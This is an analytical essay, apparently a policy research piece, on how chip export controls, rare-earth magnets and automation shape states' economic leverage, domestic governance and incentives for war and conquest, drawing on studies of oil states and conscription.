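The latest US rule covers rented computing. A Chinese company that could not buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule applies to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

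American officials have disagreed over the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the agency that administers them, pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia has since stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

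China has also turned down chips it could have bought. In 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, partly to create demand for Chinese chips. That October, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Some American officials had wanted to keep China dependent by selling it second-rate chips, but that works only if China buys them.

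### Chinese chips, smuggling and AI progress

The controls have held back China's chip output without stopping it. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made without the newest foreign machines. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Outside estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had obtained more than two million pieces of finished silicon from TSMC through an intermediary. China could use that stock only once, so it is little evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

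Smuggling has added to China's supply of AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The American government has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company and a large buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024. The investigation is part of a wider inquiry into companies that the government suspects of diverting chips to China.

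Chinese AI developers have stayed closer to the leading American ones than the chip figures would suggest. They have about a fifth of the American computing power, and the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, so they should reach the same level about 19 months later. Their models have trailed by less than that, a matter of months. Rented and smuggled chips may explain part of the difference, and Chinese developers can also learn from published American research and from the American models themselves.

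The controls may still have held Chinese developers back, since they might otherwise have trailed by less or taken the lead. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A shortage of chips also limits how many people and factories can use a model after it is built, which would matter more if AI came to run much of a country's industry.

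### Robots and the machines that make their parts

No state has yet cut another off from industrial robots in a major dispute. The United States has instead threatened to restrict its own imports. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into imported robots and industrial machinery on 2 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). On 28 October 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation in which he called these imports a threat to national security (White House, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components*, 2026).

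The proclamation sets no tariffs for now. It orders talks with trading partners and an update to the president within 180 days (by 26 April 2027) (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*). If the talks fail, the president may turn to tariffs, quotas or fees. The proclamation names no country, though it warns of cybersecurity weaknesses in components from "certain foreign entities".

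A tariff on robots would probably do little to stop American factories from replacing workers. A 25% tariff on a $50,000 robot arm adds $12,500, or about 43 cents an hour over eight years of two shifts a day, while an American worker costs about $45 an hour. The tariff would do more harm to robot makers that import their parts. Bob Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the components maker Novanta, worries most about American shortages of sensors, actuators and precision gears, according to yam News, a Taiwanese site. The Japanese companies FANUC and Yaskawa plan to expand production in the United States, but robots assembled there may still depend on foreign gears.

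The machines that make those gears also come largely from abroad. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, reports that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. American companies make many ordinary lathes and milling machines, while Japan, Germany, Austria and Switzerland supply most of the precise ones. Sun could not confirm that any American company makes precision gear grinders in volume. Imports of gear machines rose 77% in the first nine months of 2026, so the push to build more at home has so far increased this dependence.

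China's strongest hold over foreign robot makers comes from its supply of the magnets in their motors. In April 2025, Elon Musk said the new export licences for magnets had affected Tesla's Optimus humanoid, because China wanted assurances that the magnets would have no military use. China has also banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets since 2023, which slows efforts to build magnet factories elsewhere. But Chinese robot makers still buy Japanese gears, so a full cut-off between China and Japan would hurt robot production in both countries.

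### What makes leverage last

How long the leverage lasts depends mostly on how long it takes to develop a substitute, which varies widely. A company with money and experienced staff can build a magnet factory in two or three years. Advanced chipmaking equipment takes longer. Since 2019, China has been unable to buy the ASML lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028. Even if China meets that target, the substitute will have taken nine years.

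Building a factory quickly helps only if somebody pays for it and keeps it open after the crisis. Molycorp failed because buyers went back to cheaper Chinese supplies. Yet keeping an alternative supplier costs little. If American neodymium costs $50 a kilogram more than Chinese, and an electric car needs 0.6 kilograms, the carmaker pays $30 more per car. At that premium, 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year would cost about $150 million more. China's hold on rare earths lasted 15 years after the dispute with Japan largely because few customers or governments would pay sums like these.

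Stocks and backup suppliers protect a factory only if they cover the exact parts it uses. In October 2025, China blocked exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over the company. Nexperia's chips cost a few cents each, and other firms make similar ones. But carmakers have to test a replacement before they can use it, and Honda cut production in North America within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A state can therefore disrupt production by withholding an ordinary part if its customers hold little stock and have not approved another supplier.

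When several states control different stages of production, they have to agree to limit supply together. The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment, and either could later reverse that decision. China can restrict rare earths on its own, and it gives up less revenue by doing so than the United States does by withholding chips. China's magnet exports bring in roughly $3 billion a year, less than a thousandth of its total exports, whereas Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025.

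Restricting supply did push customers to reduce their dependence sooner in each of these cases, though some moved faster than others. Japan cut its purchases from China within two years. The United States guaranteed a price for rare earths three months after the April 2025 licences. Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which gave it revenue to improve its chips. But China had wanted to make its own chips long before 2022, so the controls explain only part of its progress. A state may keep its leverage longer if it never carries out its threat, since customers then have less reason to spend money on alternatives.

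The United States needs magnets from China, and China needs advanced chips, which has also limited the leverage each has over the other. In 2025 each country answered the other's restrictions with its own, and mostly won only the removal of recent measures. A state that could not retaliate, such as a small clothing exporter, would have to concede more or wait until it found another supplier.

### Whether automation makes an economy more exposed

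Whether control of a scarce input gives lasting leverage depends first on whether the input goes into the product or into the machines that make it. Suppose a factory has ten identical lines of 50 robots each, and a robot breaks beyond repair once in eight years on average. If a foreign supplier stopped selling robots and spare parts, a line on its own would stop after about two months. But the factory could close lines one at a time and use their robots as spares for the others, and eight of the ten lines would still be running after a year. If the supplier instead cut off the magnets that go into every product, all ten lines would stop as soon as the factory's stock ran out.

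When a robot breaks, a factory with workers is more adaptable than one without them, because a worker may be able to take over. Workers are of little use when an input is missing, since they cannot finish a motor without its magnet either. Even then, an automated plant saves less by closing than a staffed one, because it goes on paying for its machines.

Automation also changes how much output is at risk and how long a replacement takes. In the earlier magnet example, a two-year wait for a new source cost a factory $670 million. Suppose automation triples the factory's output and halves the wait, while its stock still lasts 60 days. The factory would lose 305 days of output instead of 670, but the loss would rise to $915 million. To keep the loss at $670 million, automation would have to cut the wait to about 283 days.

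If robots could do most building work, as Binder assumes when estimating industrial growth, they could probably shorten construction by that much. They would shorten other delays less. A government may take years to approve a refinery, and engineers need time to tune a chemical process even when the plant is ready. For lithography machines, most of the time goes into solving technical problems, so AI that does research would help more than construction robots.

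The robots would also need magnets. If each humanoid contains 3.5 kilograms of magnets, the first million would need 3,500 tonnes, about 6% of what China exported in 2024. At $50 a kilogram, that stock would cost $175 million. A government that bought it in advance could start building its own magnet plants during a cut-off. Otherwise, it would have to get the magnets from the state that was withholding them.

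## Whether states that need fewer workers govern and fight differently

No state's economy yet depends on factories that run without workers, so claims about how such a state would govern and fight rest on comparisons. Oil states are the closest comparison for government, because a small part of their workforce produces most of their export income. Researchers have also compared conscript armies with volunteer ones to study war, and examined what occupiers took from industrial countries to study conquest.

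### Oil money and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, scored 113 states on democracy from 0 to 10 between 1971 and 1997 and tested whether exports of oil and minerals, as a share of GDP, predicted the score five years later. The test controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. A state that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria, where oil exports were about 45% of GDP, scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not lower the score.

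Farming employs far more people per dollar of exports than oil does, so the difference in how farm and oil exporters are governed fits the idea that rulers listen to people whose work they need. But farm exports also bring the state less revenue, so the difference fits equally well with the idea that money corrupts rulers, however many people earn it.

Ross proposed three ways in which oil could hold back democracy. Governments with oil can tax people less and spend more on patronage, which weakens demands for a say. They can afford larger security forces. And growth based on oil does not move people into the schools and specialised jobs that help them organise. An automated economy could reproduce the first two, but the countries likely to automate first already have educated populations. They are also richer, and Ross's equation predicts less harm in richer countries. For a country of 20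 million people, $10 billion a year of new oil exports would lower the score by 0.93 points if income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points at $8,000. (This pattern follows partly from the form of the equation.)

Oil states may also differ from others in ways that no list of controls captures, such as a long history of monarchy. Researchers can address this by comparing each country only with itself over time. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did so, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) relied mainly on such comparisons, using data going back to 1800, and concluded that there was no resource curse. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found only eight where democracy tended to fall as resource income rose. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear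 pattern.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. First, a country can become more democratic and still be held back by oil, if countries without oil democratise faster. Second, foreign companies kept much of the profit for most of the period. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, as they renegotiated contracts and nationalised the industry. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. Oil's harmful effect after 1980 remains when Andersen and Ross control for each country's fixed characteristics.

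The size of that effect is uncertain. In one version of their model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers democracy over five years by 1 point on a 100-point scale if oil's effect is assumed to have changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is assumed to have changed in 1984. By their rough calculation, oil explains 3% to 4.5% of the variation in democracy within oil-producing countries since the mid-1980s, so other factors must explain most of it.

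In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a 2013 review, Ross finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect on democracies. On this evidence, if automation income works like oil income, it would be more likely to entrench the government of China than to end democracy in the United States. The effect would also depend on who receives the money. A government that hosts data centres but collects little tax from them would, like an oil state of the 1950s, have little money to buy off or repress its people, though the companies might have plenty.

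If oil income helps rulers resist democracy, losing it should make their countries more democratic. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP within ten years, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Democracy scores had not risen this way before the peak, which makes the decline in oil production a more convincing cause, although other events could have coincided with it. The finding is only limited reassurance about automation, because income from robots need not run out as oil does.

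### Norway, the Gulf and institutions that came first

*The Intelligence Curse* cites *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) as evidence that oil discoveries need not harm established democracies. Masi and Ricciuti compared each of 12 countries with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar path until the discovery. Countries that were already highly democratic, such as India and Colombia, did not become less democratic. Nearly all the others did, and on average democracy was 8% lower than in the comparison. Gabon, which introduced political reforms, was an exception.

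Masi and Ricciuti study what happens after oil discoveries peak, which is usually long before production falls. They suggest that rulers then guard the remaining oil more jealously, unless democratic institutions stop them. Their result therefore need not conflict with democracy recovering once production declines. But very few of the 12 countries were highly democratic before the peak, so the evidence that institutions protect a country comes from only a handful of cases.

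Norway is the most famous of the countries that escaped the resource curse, but its government never came to depend mainly on oil income. The state saves that income in a fund worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian, and a budget rule limits spending from the fund to about 3% of its value a year. Norway's institutions kept the government dependent on taxpayers, so they have not been tested by the loss of that dependence, which full automation would bring.

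Autocracies with similar oil wealth have treated their people differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still live in poverty. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar when the welfare spending began.

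Under this explanation, people's power depends on their ability to rebel, even where the state does not need their work. *The Intelligence Curse* objects that AI surveillance and autonomous drones could remove that ability too. If so, an automated autocracy would be more likely to resemble Equatorial Guinea than Oman.

The smaller Gulf states offer another comparison, because foreigners do most of the work there. About nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not citizens, and they have no vote or easy route to citizenship. Citizens receive well-paid state jobs, cheap housing and free health care, but have little say in government. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The arrangement depends on having few citizens to share the income. A country of 100 million would need far more income from its machines to give its people the same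 benefits.

Oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, according to work by the political scientist Thad Dunning that *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* describes. His explanation is that a government with oil can spend on the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear elections. The same would be true of automation only if the state owned the machines. If they were privately owned, a government could help everyone else only by taxing the owners, who would then have good reason to fear elections.

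### Oil states and war

In *Petro-Aggression*, Colgan defines a petrostate as one whose net oil exports are at least 10% of GDP. Between 1945 and 2001, the average petrostate entered 0.69 militarised disputes a year, compared with 0.44 for other states. These disputes range from threats of force to full-scale war. Petrostates started them at almost twice the rate of other states but were targets only 30% more often, so foreign greed for their oil cannot explain most of the difference. Petrostates were no more likely than other states to enter conflicts until about 1970, around the time their governments took control of the oil profits.

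Colgan argues that a leader with oil money can buy enough support to survive a failed war. Saddam Hussein led Iraq into two costly wars, gained nothing from either and stayed in power. But oil also gives leaders a reason to avoid war, because fighting can interrupt exports. Which effect is stronger depends on the leader. Revolutions tend to bring risk-takers to power and remove the people who could restrain them.

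In *Why Are Oil Producing States Prone To War?*, Levi summarises the estimates from Colgan's 2010 article, *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*. The last column is derived from those estimates.

| Government | Conflicts started, compared with the first row | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| Not revolutionary, with or without oil | – | 10 years |
| Revolutionary, without large oil income | +46% | 7 years |
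| Revolutionary, with large oil income | +249% | 3 years |

On these figures, income that does not depend on the population makes an aggressive leader more dangerous but does not make a cautious one aggressive. But the result rests on few cases. Jang and Smith (2021), in *Pax Petrolica?*, argue that the data support "petro-peace" better than petro-aggression. According to Colgan (2021) in *Oil and War*, their main objection is that the Iran–Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 produces the whole effect. When they account separately for the 18 observations from that war (two countries over nine years), the link between revolutionary oil states and conflict is no longer statistically significant. One war is a reason to take the mechanism seriously, but it can't show how often automated states would behave like Iran or Iraq.

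*Oil, Blood, and Strategy* (De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie, 2011) gives a different explanation for aggression by oil states, which is that powerful importers protect their suppliers, and the suppliers take more risks because they expect that protection. If this is right, the danger comes from the importers' dependence on the product, and it would also apply to a state that made scarce chips, even if that state still depended on its workers.

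Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are autocracies that long started few disputes, as Hagerdal (2021) points out. They were also American allies with limited armed forces. Those forces grew, and in 2015 Saudi Arabia and the Emirates entered Yemen's civil war. Both were rich enough to fight with few of their own people, using air power and thousands of Sudanese troops, and the Emirates also hired Colombian mercenaries. After seven years the coalition accepted a truce without defeating its enemy, the Houthis. That war fits Gartzke's prediction that states which risk few of their own people will fight longer and less decisively. Oil states can also pay others to fight without declaring war, as Iran has done with Hezbollah. Colgan lists this practice among eight ways oil contributes to conflict.

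### Whether the risk to soldiers restrains leaders

People are less willing to support a war when they or their children might have to fight in it. In a survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky, described in The National Interest's *News Flash* (2011), the prospect of a draft lowered Americans' support for war. *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity* reports two more experiments, in which Americans cared about how evenly deaths were spread across society as well as how many people died. An army of robots would remove both concerns, at least on the attacker's side.

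Politicians respond to personal risk too. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller's *No Kin in the Game* (2017) studied votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974. Legislators with sons of draft age were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription than those with daughters of the same age. A child's sex is largely a matter of chance, so the difference probably reflects the risk to the child. Once legislators' youngest sons became too old for the draft, their support for conscription rose by about 13 points within two years.

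But the same legislators were no less likely to side with Congress's supporters of war on measures unrelated to the draft. They tried harder to keep their sons out of the fighting than to stop it. The study therefore supports the claim that leaders neglect burdens that fall on other people, but not the claim that removing those burdens would lead them to start more wars.

Evidence from the Vietnam War suggests that who bears the risk of a war can change how a government fights it. Atkinson et al. compared American deaths by county before and after the draft lottery of late 1969. Before the lottery, when officials had more control over who went, deaths were 32% higher in counties where elections were not competitive. Afterwards the gap closed and casualties fell sharply. Atkinson et al. attribute the fall to a change of strategy once the government could no longer shield the voters it most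 needed. But President Nixon had already begun to withdraw troops, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, used data on 177 states from 1816 to 2011 and found that states with conscription did not start fewer conflicts, though they should have if fear of casualties kept leaders out of war. If anything, conscription was associated with more conflicts. States in which a larger share of the population served were not more restrained either.

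A draft may restrain states from going to war without this showing in the data, partly because states introduce drafts when they expect to fight. Most drafts also affect few families. Denmark conscripts about 6.5% of the men in each age group, and draftees were only a fifth of the Americans who served during the Vietnam era. Even so, a strong restraint should have shown up in two centuries of data. The argument about robot armies is weakest where it assumes that public opinion affects the decision to fight. The data cannot settle the most extreme case, in which no soldiers are at risk, because every army in them put some at risk.

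### When a large population is a cost

People also cost their state money. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that common measures of power, such as GDP, exaggerate the strength of poor and populous countries, because they ignore what a state spends to feed, police and protect its people. China had the world's largest economy for much of the 19th century but lost wars to Britain and Japan, partly because little was left over for its armed forces. Nobody has good figures for those costs across two centuries, so Beckley uses an approximation:

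Power = GDP × GDP per head

In Beckley's tests, GDP multiplied by GDP per head predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers better than GDP alone. Suppose one state has a billion people and a GDP of $10 trillion, while another has 100 million people and a GDP of $5 trillion. The larger state is twice as powerful by GDP, but the smaller one is 2.5 times as powerful by Beckley's measure, because its GDP per head is five times as high. If robots then add $10 trillion to each economy, the smaller state becomes 5.6 times as powerful as the larger one by the same measure, because its gain is divided among fewer people.

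Oil and gas states show the limits of Beckley's formula, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head. Qatar has a GDP of about $215 billion, or $75,000 per head, while Iran has about $400 billion, or $4,500 per head. The formula therefore implausibly rates Qatar as nine times as powerful as Iran, even though Qatar has to buy its weapons abroad and relies on American protection. An automated industrial state could make its own weapons, so the formula might fit it better than Qatar, but Beckley tested the formula on states whose own people did the work.

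The measure also implies that if people no longer produced anything, a government could cut spending on schools or health to fund its armed forces at little economic cost. This incentive strengthens the worry in *The Intelligence Curse*, because military competition could push even a well-meaning government to neglect its people.

### What occupiers took from industrial countries

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argued that a conqueror can profit from a modern economy. Nazi Germany made occupied France pay it sums that economic historians later put at around half of French output in 1943. Liberman also studied the Japanese empire and Soviet rule in eastern Europe. People in industrial countries depend on wages and on goods from elsewhere, so most kept working under occupation, and a ruthless occupier could break up organised resistance.

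Workers' resistance did matter in the Ruhr, Germany's coal and steel region, which French and Belgian troops occupied in January 1923. Miners and railwaymen refused to work for them, and the German government printed money to pay the strikers. For months the occupiers got little coal. Germany gave up in September because the strike was ruining its currency, and according to Liberman, the occupation then became profitable. France would have avoided that delay if the mines and railways had been automated.

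Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that the spread of production across countries has since made conquest less profitable. A conqueror would capture only some of the stages needed to make a product, and the companies that own the rest could refuse to deal with it. Foreign investors would stay away, and skilled people would leave or stop inventing. Brooks limits this argument to advanced economies, and thinks conquest can still be profitable where wealth comes from natural resources or simple production.

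Liberman's main cases come from a time when a country made most of a product at home, so Brooks is probably the better guide to an invasion of Taiwan or South Korea. Automation weakens one of Brooks's reasons, because the occupier would depend less on skilled people. But the occupier would still need foreign parts, and would also need software.

### Machines that stop working for a new owner

The earlier example of a captured region can show how much these needs matter. Machines there produced $100 billion a year, and the occupier spent $25 billion on its garrison and $15 billion on repairs. Suppose again that a robot lasts eight years on average.

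| After the occupation | Output a year | Occupier's gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everything keeps running | $100 billion | +$60 billion |
| No new robots from abroad, after five years | $54 billion | +$14 billion |
| Foreign suppliers withhold inputs for two-thirds of output | $33 billion | −$7 billion |
| Owners lock the software, and nothing runs | $0 | −$25 billion |

An embargo on robots alone would be a weak defence, because the occupier would still make a profit for about seven years. An embargo on inputs would work once stocks ran out, and a software lock would work immediately. With human workers in the same region, the occupier lost $5 billion a year. Automation therefore raises both the possible gain and the possible loss from conquest.

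Owners have already locked captured machines. CNN reported that Russian troops took nearly $5 million of farm equipment from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, in 2022, and found on reaching Chechnya that someone had disabled it remotely. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely switch off the chipmaking machines it had supplied to TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Such a lock deters an invader only if the invader knows about it and expects the owner to use it. AI that could rewrite the machines' control software would weaken that deterrent.

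A remote switch is also dangerous in peacetime, because a foreign supplier or a hacker could use it. The computer worm Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant by taking over controllers made by the German company Siemens. A plant without workers thus avoids sabotage by people inside it, but an enemy can sabotage it from another continent.

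Iraq and Russia each captured an asset that needed few workers to be valuable, but gained little from it. Iraq seized Kuwait's oil fields in August 1990, but within days the United Nations banned countries from buying the oil, and Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells when a coalition drove them out. Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, Europe's largest, in March 2022. Three years later it was supplying no electricity because power lines were damaged, a source of cooling water had been lost, and running reactors near a front line was dangerous. Automation would not remove these obstacles, which came from the reaction of other states or the war itself.

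### How automation could steady relations between states

A government that expects to be weaker in 20 years may prefer to fight now. Before 1914, Germany's leaders feared that Russia's growth would put them in this position. Beckley has found that great powers whose long booms ended often became more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad, and he thinks China may do the same. If robots made up for China's shrinking workforce, its leaders would have less reason to think they should act before the country weakened.

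Automation could also remove a restraint on war. The political scientist Mark Haas argued in *A Geriatric Peace?* (2007) that ageing would make great powers more peaceful, because pensions and health care would take money from their armed forces. If automation generated the money to fund pensions, it would leave more for the armed forces. A state that automated after its rival might also become more afraid of decline even as it grew richer, because that fear depends partly on how well rivals are doing.

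Automated states would still need magnets, chips, ores and fuel from one another, which gives each a reason to keep the peace as long as it expects supplies to continue. In 1941 Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Dependence had restrained Japan while the oil flowed, but the cutoff gave it a reason to act before its reserves ran out. Export controls on inputs that an entire economy depends on could have the same effect.

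People can keep political power after they stop working. Retired people in rich democracies produce little that the market pays for, yet governments spend about 8% of GDP on their pensions and are reluctant to cut them. Pensioners' votes protect them, but they also depend on younger people who work, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves.

Some direct evidence of how voters respond when machines take their work comes from Mexico. *The Political Economy of Automation and Fragmented Production* (Boix, González-Rostani and Owen, 2025) uses a method like Faber's to compare Mexican regions by how much they competed with American robots. The more exposed regions voted more for left-wing populists who promised redistribution and an active industrial policy. They also had more homicides and drug-related crime, probably because some people who lost factory jobs went to work for the cartels. Workers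 whose economic value had fallen still influenced elections, but the Mexican state still depended on its people's taxes.

Alaska has paid its residents a share of the earnings from its oil fund every year since 1982. Residents do no work for the money, and for decades politicians were very reluctant to cut the payment. After oil revenue collapsed, the governor halved it in 2016. Since then, voters have kept the payment from being abolished but have not been able to stop legislators from setting its size each year according to what the budget allows.
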